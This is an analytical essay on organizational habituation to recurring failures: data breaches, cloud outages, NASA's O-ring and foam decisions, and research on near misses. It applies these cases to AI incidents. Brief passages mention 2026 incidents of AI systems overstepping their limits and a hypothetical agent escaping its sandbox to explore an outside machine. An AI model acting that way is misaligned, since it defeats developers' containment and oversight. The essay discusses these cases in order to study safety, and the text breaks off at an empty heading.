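# How Organizations Get Used to Recurring Failures, and What This Means for AI Incidents

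## What habituation to failure means and when it is a mistake

Habituation to failure is the tendency of an organization, and of the people who oversee it, to respond less each time the same kind of failure recurs, even though they have learned nothing that makes the failure less dangerous. In psychology, habituation is the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus. Sociologists and engineers have studied the organizational version mostly in spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power, where it can end in a fatal accident. Data breaches and computer outages also recur, but their consequences are milder. They cost money and cause trouble, and the organization nearly always carries on. A run of incidents in 2026 in which AI systems overstepped their limits raises the question of whether organizations will become habituated to AI failures too.

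Facebook's losses of user data between 2018 and 2021 illustrate the pattern. In March 2018 news outlets reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the data of up to 87 million users. Some prominent users deleted the app and several advertisers paused their ads, according to Fox Business' *Facebook shares hit all-time high despite data breach fallout* (2018), and Congress questioned the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In September 2019 about 419 million records turned up on a server without a password. *Facebook left 419 million phone numbers exposed* (Harris, 2019) reported that Facebook thought the true number was about half that, because of duplicates. In April 2021 the details of some 533 million users appeared on a hacking forum. On the next trading day Facebook's shares rose about 3% to a record, according to TheWrap's *Facebook’s Stock Hits Record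 High Despite Massive Data Leak*.

That week a Facebook representative accidentally sent a journalist an internal email. BGR's *Facebook Wants To Convince You That Huge Personal Data Leaks Are Normal* reproduced the text, and Facebook confirmed to Vice that it was authentic. According to the email, coverage in leading publications had dropped 30% in 48 hours, and discussion on social media had dropped 50%. If the decline continued, the company would make no further statements. In the longer term, it expected more such incidents and wanted to "normalize the fact that this activity happens regularly".

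The case is more complicated than the sequence suggests. Most news stories lose a third of their coverage within days, and Facebook's shares had also reached a record within months of the 2018 scandal. Regulators also kept responding. The US Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion in 2019, and the Irish Data Protection Commission (2022) opened an inquiry within two weeks of the 2021 leak and ended it with a fine of €265 million. Some responses weakened and others did not, which is a good reason to ask of any such case whose response weakened and why.

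### The vocabulary

A *chronic non-fatal failure* is one that keeps recurring and causes loss, but neither kills people nor destroys the organization. T-Mobile, the third-largest US wireless carrier, suffered data breaches in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The first affected 76.6 million people and the one in 2023 another 37 million. The company agreed to a $31.5 million settlement, half to be paid as a penalty and half to be spent on its own security, according to Insurance Journal's *FCC Says It Has Reached $31.5 Million Settlement With T-Mobile* (2024). It had 119.7 million customers at the time. Outages recur too. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has published post-mortems of service failures in its Northern Virginia region from 2017, 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 the region failed again for nearly 15 hours, which took down or slowed Snapchat, Venmo and many other services.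 It is the oldest AWS region and usually the cheapest, according to Uptime Institute's *AWS outage* (2025), which partly explains why so many customers use it.

A *near miss* is an event that could have ended in serious harm but did not, partly by luck. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes it as a chain of events that needed only one more to become an accident. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, emphasize the role of chance, which is what matters here. If a backup generator starts when the power fails, the system has worked as designed. If the generator doesn't start, but the power happens to return before the batteries run out, the operator has had a near miss. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, mention larger near misses at very large data centers, which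 could have brought down a regional power grid.

A *precursor* is a small failure that shares causes with a possible large one, so it is evidence about the large one. Engineers often use the word more broadly. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) applies it to all conditions, events and sequences that lead up to accidents. The Facebook leak of 2021 had precursors in the narrower sense. Attackers had built the data set by feeding phone numbers into the tool that matches a user's address book with Facebook accounts, and collecting the names that came back. Facebook had already repaired flaws in that tool in 2013 and 2017, according to *What Really Caused Facebook's 500M-User Data Leak?*, a WIRED article that Winant (2021) forwarded to a security mailing list.

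A *warning signal* is information about a danger that reaches somebody who could act on it. A precursor is not a warning signal if nobody notices it. Warning signals can also arrive without a failure, such as when an outside researcher reports a weakness. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that several researchers claimed Facebook had known for years about weaknesses in its contact import tool. If they are right, Facebook had a warning signal as well as precursors.

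OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines the last term, *AI incident*, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. This distinction is awkward for the study of warnings. Suppose an agent, meaning an AI model that takes actions on computers over many steps, gets out of its sandbox, the isolated environment where its developers are testing it, and looks around on an outside machine without damaging anything. That may be only a hazard by the OECD's definitions, yet developers stand to learn most from this sort of event. It is more useful to define an AI incident more widely, as an event in which an AI system's behavior caused harm or broke limits set for it, in testing or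 in use.

### When tolerance is reasonable

Nobody can treat every failure as an emergency. The National Academy of Engineering committee described the trade-off for systems in which staff report precursors. If the threshold for reporting is high, people miss significant events, especially kinds they did not anticipate, but if it is low, false alarms overwhelm the analysts and staff come to think the reports are worthless. Some failures are also reasonable to accept. If an online shop loses a few minutes of sales each month to server restarts, knows the cost, bears it itself and would have to spend more to prevent it, the shop is right to accept the loss. From outside, this looks just like habituation, but four questions help to tell them apart.

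**Did anyone measure the danger, or only see that no disaster followed?** A run of harmless incidents is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than people feel it is. If each incident has a probability *p* of turning into a disaster, and incidents are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them unharmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten incidents and *p* = 0.26, that is about 5%. So after ten harmless incidents, an organization cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that each one carried a one-in-four chance of disaster. Ruling out a chance higher than one in a hundred takes about 300 harmless incidents of the same kind, in a system that nobody has changed in the meantime. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that NASA's managers came to accept damage to the space shuttle's seals because the shuttle kept returning. They had far fewer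 than 300 flights to go on.

**Did anyone choose the accepted level, or did it drift there?** A company that promises 99.99% availability has decided in advance to put up with about 53 minutes of downtime a year, and it can notice when it goes over. Drift leaves no such mark. Schneier, in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, applied to computer security the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the process by which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard as normal. People drop security practices once these become inconvenient, Schneier argued, and false alarms wear down a team's diligence. There is some support for this in data centers. When Donnellan and colleagues asked operators how human error most often contributed to their outages, 59% named staff who did not follow procedures. The written standard was still in force in those places, and practice had moved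 away from it. (A survey answer of this kind cannot show how gradually that happened, or whether the procedure was any good.)

**Who bears the loss?** In a survey of 1,040 US consumers for the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026), 80% had received a breach notice in the past year. Of those, 88% reported at least one bad consequence, such as more spam calls or an attempt to take over an account. The 88% figure is uncertain because respondents can hardly know which breach caused which call, but these costs clearly fall on people who had no say in the company's security budget. Economists call such costs externalities. They make habituation harder to diagnose, because a firm that ignores losses borne by others may have measured those losses well and chosen its level of security carefully. The Facebook email seems closer to this than to habituation, because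 the staff expected more leaks, planned for them, and hoped everyone else would get used to them.

**Do the small failures share causes with a large one?** If they do not, the harm from tolerating them is just the sum of the small losses. If they do, each one is a precursor, and ignoring it also discards information about the large one. The National Academy of Engineering noted that near misses preceded the Concorde crash of 2000 and the Paddington train crash in London, and that some of the same events recurred in the accidents. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because investigators look for precursors after a disaster and seldom count the similar events that led nowhere. The Academy's committee warned about this kind of hindsight. Still, shared causes can make it a mistake to tolerate small failures even when every other consideration favors it. A firm may have measured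 its small failures, chosen to live with them and borne all the losses from them, but left the risk of a large failure out of its estimate.

### How common the failures are

The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit, has tracked public reports of data compromises for two decades. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Data Breaches Hit Record High but Victim Numbers Decline*, the center counts breaches, accidental exposures and new leaks of previously stolen data as compromises. The 2025 total was a record, 79% higher than five years before. The center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace for Record* (2026) reports 1,803 compromises in the first half of 2026, which would make about 3,600 over a full year. The Uptime Institute, where Donnellan and colleagues work, has the fullest series on outages. It advises data center operators and surveys them annually.

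| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US data compromises (Identity Theft Resource Center) | 3,202 | 3,152 | 3,322 |
| Breach notices with no information about the attack (same source) | 45% | 65% | 70% |
| Publicly reported outages (Donnellan and colleagues) | 110 | 119 | 122 |
| Operators with an impactful outage in the past three years (same source) | 55% | 53% | 50% |

Reported breaches are rising, while outages have become rarer for the individual operator. In 2020, 74% of operators had had an impactful outage in the past three years, and that share has since fallen. People who worry less about data center outages than they did in 2020 therefore have a reason to, at least as far as frequency goes. But the outages have not become less severe. Among operators that had one, 10% rated their worst outage serious or severe in 2025, compared with 9% the year before, and one in five put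 the cost of their latest impactful outage above $1 million. Donnellan and colleagues caution that stable performance does not mean lower risk, because operators are running more complex systems closer to the limits of the power supply.

These totals are a poor guide to danger, partly because the number of breaches is only weakly related to the number of people affected. Victim notices fell from 1.37 billion in 2024 to about 279 million in 2025, even though 2025 was a record year for compromises. They rose to 471 million in the first half of 2026, and a single breach, at the education platform Canvas, accounted for 58% of them. Organizations also disclose causes less often than they used to. In 2020 nearly every organization that reported a breach explained how it had happened, but only 24% of notices in the first half of 2026 included the cause. Without the cause, an outsider cannot tell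 whether two breaches have anything in common, and so cannot judge whether either was a precursor.

Many failures are also never counted. The Uptime Institute rates the accuracy of public outage reports as poor and no longer collects the trivial ones, and distributed systems can absorb a fault so smoothly that nobody records an outage. Most near misses produce no notice. Companies also have some say in what counts as a breach. Facebook's Clark (2021) wrote in *The Facts on News Reports About Facebook Data* that the attackers had got the 2021 data "not through hacking our systems but by scraping it", and the company did not notify the users. According to the article Winant forwarded, this was partly because so many similar collections of data were already in circulation.

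Habituation is a change in how people respond to failures, so a count of failures alone cannot show it. The evidence has to come from comparing what engineers, managers, customers, investors, insurers and regulators did after the first failure with what they did after the fifth.

### Two questions about AI

The first question is whether these same groups will act on AI incidents or, as with many breaches, accept them as a routine drawback of a useful technology. The second is whether accepting them would make a larger AI failure harder to predict.

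Answering yes to the first question does not settle the second. If the small incidents have little in common with the failures that people fear most, then getting used to them risks only the small harms. Warnings could also weaken while developers repair every fault, if there are so many incidents that the few important ones get the same routine repair as the rest. Both questions are harder to answer for AI than for breaches because, as the National Academy of Engineering committee said of new technologies in general, it may be impossible to define precisely which events should be reported while a technology is immature. An organization that cannot define those events has trouble measuring the danger, so it has little to judge it by except its own survival so far.

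## How repeated anomalies and near misses come to look safe

NASA judged how dangerous two space shuttle defects were largely from the shuttles' safe returns. Hot gas was damaging the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and in January 1986 it burned through a joint and destroyed Challenger. Foam insulation was falling off the fuel tank during launches, and in January 2003 a large piece broke open the wing of Columbia, which disintegrated on its way home. Each accident killed a crew of seven. NASA had known about both defects since 1981, investigated them repeatedly, and cleared the shuttle to fly each time.

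Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who coined the term normalization of deviance, explained the Challenger decisions as a repeating cycle of five steps. Engineers notice a signal of possible danger, officials acknowledge the danger on the record, engineers review the evidence, officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. The problem arises in the review, because reviewers compare the new anomaly with whatever they accepted last time instead of the original design standard. The limit of acceptable risk can therefore move a long way in steps that each look small.

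Organizations also revise their standards for good reasons. Unjustified revisions are hard to catch because they produce the same paperwork as justified ones.

### O-rings before Challenger

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup for the first, and a layer of putty shielded them from the burning fuel. A similar joint connected the nozzle. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

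One full round of Vaughan's cycle took about two months in 1984. In February, after shuttle mission 41-B, engineers found erosion on two primary O-rings. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA in charge of the boosters, began tracking the problem. For the review, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. It also cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. On March 30 the top-level review accepted the possibility of some erosion, and the next shuttle flew on April 6. The standard had changed from allowing no gas to reach the rings to allowing gas to erode up to 0.090 inches of a ring, with a margin of about 5%.

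| Mission | What engineers found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | First erosion of a primary O-ring in flight, 0.053 inches deep | Did not raise it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion of two primary O-rings | Accepted erosion up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Hot gas past primary O-rings, after the coldest launch so far | Accepted Thiokol's view that this was "not desirable but is acceptable" |
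| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary O-ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, and its backup by 0.032 | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it six times in a row |

The last of these rounds should have broken the cycle, because the erosion was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, which required his staff to resolve the problem or explain it before each flight. They explained it by concluding that the primary ring had never sealed and that a leak test at low pressure had failed to reveal this. They expected a test at higher pressure to prevent a repeat. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out to Mulloy that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, the calculation for the other joints was suspect too.

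The remedy also made the erosion more common. High-pressure leak tests blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. When the test pressure on the nozzle joint went from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with anomalies there rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds it reached 88%. Witnesses from Thiokol and NASA told the Commission that they had known of the connection. They accepted more frequent damage in exchange for a more reliable test of the seal.

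NASA's official ratings should have worked against this drift. From 1980 the joint was rated "Criticality 1R", which meant that its complete failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup, the second ring. Tests then showed that the joint flexed under pressure and the second ring might not seal, so in December 1982 Marshall changed the rating to the stricter Criticality 1, which meant there was no backup. NASA's rules required a backup, but headquarters waived that requirement in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Managers went on assuming that the second ring would nearly always work, and several documents still listed the joint as 1R. The inquiry into the Columbia accident later described this as a demotion from 1 to 1R, but the Commission's more detailed account suggests that the formal rating stayed at 1 and people kept using the old one.

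On January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, staff at Marshall marked the O-ring problem as closed. Mulloy told the Commission that this was a clerical error. Thiokol had requested the closure, and its engineer Brian Russell had given 17 reasons for it, although nobody had yet found a repair. Marshall wanted old problems off the list, and when Russell was asked why he had proposed closing this one, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

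### Foam before Columbia

The rules on foam were equally strict at first. The shuttle's specification allowed essentially no debris from the critical part of the tank, because even a thumbnail could mark the heat-resistant tiles on the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. Columbia needed more than 300 new tiles after the first shuttle flight. Engineers said they would have had trouble clearing that flight for launch if they had known what would fall off. But the orbiter had survived, and over the whole program orbiters came back with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

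Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand near one of the struts that held the orbiter to the tank. After the first known loss there, in 1983, NASA declared an "in-flight anomaly", which meant that a named part of NASA had to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly once technicians had repaired the tiles, and the paperwork contains nothing about stopping the foam from coming off.

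In 1992 a piece of foam about 26 by 10 inches came off the ramp. One NASA office closed the case as an "accepted risk", a known threat that NASA had decided to tolerate. Another closed it because it did not consider foam loss a safety issue. By 1993 managers were describing foam damage as "in-family", NASA's term for a problem it had seen before, analyzed and believed it understood. NASA had introduced this category after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention, and as a result familiar ones got less.

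The final downgrade came in October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last. Foam from the ramp hit one of the boosters and left a hole about 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep in its insulation. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done after every earlier loss from the ramp that it knew of. Managers instead assigned an "action", which did not have to be finished before the next launch, and they let its deadline slip until after Columbia's flight.

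The argument for flying in the meantime was that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. The briefing slides also stated, incorrectly, that the ramp's design had not changed, and NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area on the next flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked at the 72 flights with adequate pictures and found that the left ramp had lost foam on seven, or about one in ten. NASA had missed two of these losses at the time, and another was on Columbia's final flight. The safety office's estimate of the risk was so low partly because its calculation started after the last loss NASA knew of, and partly because it included the right ramp, which had never shed foam.

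After Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, a piece of foam 21 to 27 inches long struck its left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a case study by NASA (2011). Engineers asked for pictures of the wing from military cameras, but managers turned them down. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that engineers, who normally had to show that it was safe to fly, now had to show that it was unsafe, as they had on the eve of Challenger's launch. Only the pictures could have shown whether Columbia was unsafe.

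### Why the signals looked harmless

NASA did stop launches for some faults, sometimes for months, over wiring malfunctions and cracks in parts whose failure would plainly destroy the vehicle. Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that NASA treated O-ring and foam problems differently from these faults because of the kind of information they produced.

Some signals were *mixed*, with good news following bad. After the erosion of November 1981, no joint between booster segments showed damage again until February 1984, which encouraged engineers to think they understood the problem. Other signals were *weak*, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. Thiokol attributed part of the damage on mission 51-C to the worst temperature change in Florida's history, and few people expected such cold again soon. The O-rings were at 53 degrees Fahrenheit on that flight, and at 31 degrees when Challenger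 took off a year later. Other signals became *routine*. From April 1985, the nozzle joints showed erosion or heating on eight of nine flights. Damage that frequent looked like evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted.

Vaughan's classification helps explain the failure, but it is limited as a guide because a signal that looks weak may in fact be weak. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle with many anomalies on every mission, and engineers who judged an odd event unlikely to recur must have been right most of the time.

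Schedules and budgets also influenced which problems got attention. NASA depended on Congress for money each year and had promised frequent flights, and it came to treat keeping the schedule as part of doing the job well. Vaughan calls this a "culture of production." Engineers were working on permanent fixes for both defects when the accidents happened, but they did not hurry, because official reviews had called the defects minor and minor problems did not justify delaying a launch. When Thiokol's engineers recommended, the night before Challenger's launch, that NASA not fly with O-rings colder than 53 degrees, Mulloy replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

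The schedule's effect on any one decision is harder to establish. Two officials told the Rogers Commission that headquarters had approved the 1983 waiver so that the next shuttle could fly, but the official who signed it denied this. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded only that a deadline for the International Space Station "appears to have influenced" the October 2002 downgrade.

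Vaughan argues that nobody higher up intervened because of structural secrecy, meaning that an organization's structure can hide the seriousness of a problem from overseers without anyone concealing it. Before each launch, the project team's analysis passed through four levels of review, and each level relied on the one below and had less time for detail. After mission 51-C, an 18-page briefing mentioned that cold made leaks more likely. By the time it reached the top level, it had been cut to a single chart that didn't mention temperature. The top two levels never learned of the launch constraint either. Safety staff were too few, and too dependent on the programs they supervised, to run their own tests. The Rogers Commission was surprised to find that nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to the teleconference on the eve of Challenger's launch.

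Headquarters did have the facts at least once, which complicates this account. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every case of O-ring erosion so far. The Commission considered the briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. However, the briefing concluded that it was safe to keep flying, and the listeners had no independent analysis to set against that conclusion. Vaughan's point still holds in a narrower form. The problem was less that the overseers lacked information than that they lacked a reason to interpret it differently from the people who supplied it.

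### How much of this is hindsight?

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared the O-ring decisions to Russian roulette. When the shuttle flew with erosion and nothing happened, he said, managers lowered their standards a little for the next flight. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and had failed to prevent a predictable accident.

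The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, on whose staff Vaughan worked as a researcher and writer, rejected the comparison. A Russian roulette player knows that the next shot may be fatal, whereas NASA's staff believed, with an official analysis to support them, that the next flight would be safe. Each decision seemed correct on its own. Vaughan had started from a less charitable view. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she had planned to examine the rule violations reported by the Commission to test whether the launch was a case of misconduct. A reviewer quoted there concluded that her findings challenged some of the conclusions she had set out to validate.

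If the participants could not see the pattern, it may be partly a product of hindsight. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, argue that small failures which cause no immediate harm are the most common and most pernicious near misses. Near misses preceded every disaster and business crisis they studied, according to a passage from the work that a blog quoted in 2019. Banja (2010), in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, traces many serious medical errors to violations of standards that hospital staff had come to regard as normal. As with the Concorde and Paddington crashes, these findings are hard to interpret without a count of similar cases in which no serious harm followed. The two shuttle histories also follow the defects that killed crews, not the many others that NASA accepted without consequence.

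Warnings from the time partly answer this objection. In 1977 Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it "unacceptable" to leave the joint's design unchanged. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol wrote to a vice president that a joint failure could kill people. These warnings are not conclusive, since a project this large produces many that turn out to be groundless. But NASA also had data showing that O-ring damage was more common on colder flights. On the eve of the launch, managers looked only at the temperatures of the flights with damage and saw no pattern. The Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest is about 1 in 300, which anyone at NASA could have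 calculated before the accident.

Hindsight limits what Vaughan's account can predict, though I don't think it refutes the account. Engineers can use it to understand how a dangerous defect can come to look ordinary, but not to identify which of today's ordinary-looking defects is dangerous.

### How far should safe returns reassure anyone?

A simple example shows how far safe returns should change an engineer's mind. Suppose engineers find damage and consider two hypotheses equally likely. Either the damage causes the loss of the vehicle on 0.1% of the flights where it occurs, or on 10% of them. Ten flights with the damage then return safely.

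If the damage is nearly harmless, the chance of ten safe returns is 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.990. If it is dangerous, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the dangerous hypothesis is now

0.349 / (0.349 + 0.990) ≈ 0.26.

Suppose engineers think a type of damage is equally likely to destroy the vehicle on 10% of damaged flights or on 0.1% of them. After ten damaged flights return safely, the probability that the higher rate is correct falls from 50% to 26%. The chance of losing the vehicle on the next damaged flight is then about 2.7% (0.26 × 10% + 0.74 × 0.1%), compared with about 5% at the start. The engineers have good reason to feel better, but the risk has only roughly halved, and few people would board an aircraft with those odds. The probability of the higher rate would fall below 1% only after about 45 safe returns in a row. Before Challenger, only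 seven flights had come back with damage in the joints between booster segments.

The result depends heavily on the initial probability given to the dangerous hypothesis. If the engineers had solid independent grounds for thinking the damage harmless and started that probability at only 1%, ten safe returns would leave it at about 0.4% and the risk on the next flight at about 0.14%. The initial confidence therefore needs good justification, and NASA had little. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that in both cases engineers understood what was happening but never why.

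The calculation also assumes that all flights are alike and that people observe only whether the crew returns safely. Neither was true of the shuttle. Challenger flew in far colder weather than any earlier mission. On another flight, a ring came back with nearly twice the supposed maximum erosion. This was evidence that the theory behind the maximum was wrong, and it should have raised the probability of the dangerous hypothesis even though the crew got home. Counting that flight as another success ignored the erosion, which was more informative than the safe return.

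### Experiments on near misses

People tend to count near misses as successes. Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The near-miss manager's ratings were similar to the successful manager's and significantly different from the failed manager's. Raters who considered the role of luck should have rated the near-miss manager lower than the successful one.

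In a second set of experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. In one comparison, described in the supplement to Dillon and Tinsley, everyone saw the same data on failures, and one group also read a final paragraph about near misses. Some of the student participants planned a vehicle's daily operations for a payoff and could consult estimates of wheel damage. Participants who knew of near misses made riskier choices because the situation felt less dangerous to them.

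These participants' sense of danger fell, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley therefore found that Bayesian learning from the extra evidence, as in the example above, did not explain the results well. They speculate that the feeling of danger comes from association and the probability estimate from following rules, so one can change without the other. If that's right, an organization could keep an accurate probability in its risk register while its managers became steadily more relaxed about the risk.

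Not every near miss has this effect. According to the abstract of Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), reproduced by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and encouraged more precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, booking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different amounts of real expertise.

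An article on PreventionWeb by the same research group calls the two kinds "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. If a hurricane passes over a house and leaves it standing, a resilient near miss, the owner may conclude that the house can withstand hurricanes, which is a reason to stay when the next warning comes. If a tree also fell a yard from the bedroom, a vulnerable near miss, the owner can vividly picture what the storm could have done and attributes the escape to luck, which may not hold again. The physical danger could be identical in both cases. *How near misses* (Dillon-Merrill, 2020) concludes that publishing the costs and probabilities of a hazard may not be enough to make people act, because they evaluate the same figures differently after different experiences.

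In December 1988, NASA had a vulnerable near miss, the kind that makes the danger obvious. Debris from a booster knocked a tile off the orbiter Atlantis and exposed its skin to the heat of re-entry. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminum plate, and the mission's commander later told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that without the plate the heat might have burned through. During the flight, mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on a robotic arm. NASA changed the booster material and closed the case. Fourteen years later, managers knew that debris had hit Columbia but declined to have anyone look for damage. A vulnerable near miss can evidently make an organization careful for a while without changing what it does in the long run.

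The experiments are limited because they tested individuals making a few decisions, mostly about invented situations, whereas NASA's decisions involved hundreds of specialists over many years. But the experiments allow a comparison that the accident histories cannot, because people with and without near-miss information faced the same problem, and the cases were not chosen for having ended in disaster.

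### Which failures do organizations learn from?

Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley examined the safety records of large US airlines from 1990 to 2007, when the industry was already collecting reports of incidents that had caused no accident. According to Georgetown University's summary, *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from a near miss when it fell into a recognized category and people knew that this category had caused accidents before. They appear to have learned little from other near misses.

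This fits the shuttle cases quite well, since NASA grounded the fleet for cracked parts that everyone associated with disaster but kept flying with foam loss, which it had classified as a maintenance issue. It is also more encouraging than the laboratory results, because it suggests that organizations can stop counting near misses as successes once they know what a near miss could lead to. For a new kind of danger, though, they usually learn this from the first accident.

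The researchers give the example of a Southwest Airlines flight that ran off the runway at Burbank, California, in March 2000, broke through a metal fence and stopped near a gas station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk". The maneuver had worked before, even though the runway was short for a Boeing 737. Investigators thought the accident probably would not have happened on a longer runway.

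Even a careful count of near misses can be ambiguous. Madsen and colleagues cite a month of surveillance at four US airports, during which no aircraft collided on the taxiways but some came within three seconds of a possible collision. Atlanta had 21 such events and Minneapolis-St. Paul had 6, which could mean that Atlanta is more dangerous or that its controllers are better at handling aircraft close together. According to the Georgetown University summary, near collisions were 31% more frequent at Atlanta, but the figures it gives do not support this. Atlanta had one per 12,065 encounters between aircraft and Minneapolis one per 10,768, so Atlanta's rate was slightly lower. Memphis had only 5 events but by far the highest rate, one per 3,287. Someone who looked only at the totals would have worried about Atlanta rather than Memphis, and even the rates don't show whether skill or luck prevented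 collisions.

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that organizations that launched rockets into orbit learned more effectively from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. Together with the experiments, this suggests why organizations so easily fail to learn from near misses. If managers record a near miss as a success, the organization may learn less from it than it would from a failure.

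Lessons from failure can still fade, as they did at NASA between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. After Challenger, the agency set up systems to record every anomaly and track trends. Budget cuts then reduced the safety staff, Vaughan writes, and a growing run of successful missions made the cuts seem reasonable. Columbia took off after 87 missions without a major accident. When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked NASA for its trend data, the agency took surprisingly long to compile it.

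## How data loss, outages and breaches become routine in companies

NASA had to clear each anomaly before the next launch, so somebody had to write down why it was safe to fly. Companies rarely face such a deadline because their computers run all the time, so a weakness can stay in place for years without anyone deciding that it is acceptable. Somebody postpones a repair because other work is more urgent, or grants an exception and forgets to end it. Staff stop reading an alert that is usually wrong. When something breaks, they restore the service and return to what they were doing.

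The software engineer Dan Luu described this in a 2015 essay, *Normalization of deviance*. New employees are appalled by some practice, and their colleagues assure them that everybody knows about it. Months later they no longer notice it, and they give the next recruit the same assurance. Luu drew on his own experience and other engineers' stories, so the essay can't show how common this is. Official inquiries and companies' post-mortems provide firmer evidence about particular cases, but like the shuttle histories, they leave out the postponed repairs that never caused a problem.

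### Repairs that wait

In May and June 2023, hackers broke into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They used a stolen signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems used to mark login tokens as genuine, to forge tokens for the accounts. The fullest account of the breach is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US panel drawn from government and industry, identified the hackers as Storm-0558, a group it linked to the Chinese government.

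Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Companies replace such keys regularly because a stolen key is useless once it has expired. Microsoft had automated the replacement for business accounts, but the consumer system was more than 20 years old and staff still changed its keys by hand, at long intervals. Microsoft intended to automate this too, but had not done so by 2021, when it had a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It then stopped replacing consumer keys.

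The pause is easy to understand, because another botched key change might have caused another outage, an old key caused no visible trouble, and automation was supposed to make the manual process unnecessary anyway. But Microsoft had no alert for the age of active keys, so staff got no reminder that the pause was still in effect. By acting on what it had learned from one failure, the company made a different failure more likely. NASA had made a similar trade when it accepted more O-ring damage in exchange for a more reliable leak test.

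People at Microsoft knew that they had stopped changing the keys and that the replacement system was unfinished, but not that a consumer key could also open business email. Customers had asked for a single place to look up the valid keys for both kinds of account. Microsoft provided one, but did not adequately update the software meant to tell the two kinds of key apart. The Board found that without this flaw, the hackers could not have reached the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other business customer. So even a careful estimate in 2021 of the risk from an old consumer key would have been too low. A decision to postpone a repair depends on what the weakness could lead to, which can change during the delay.

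The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's corporate culture "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". Login secrets were a known target, since security researchers had linked Storm-0558 to a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies and to a 2011 theft of secret keys from the security firm RSA. Other large cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. The verdict on Microsoft's culture is broad, given that it rests largely on one intrusion, although the Board also cited a separate break-in that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024.

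### Exceptions and accepted risks

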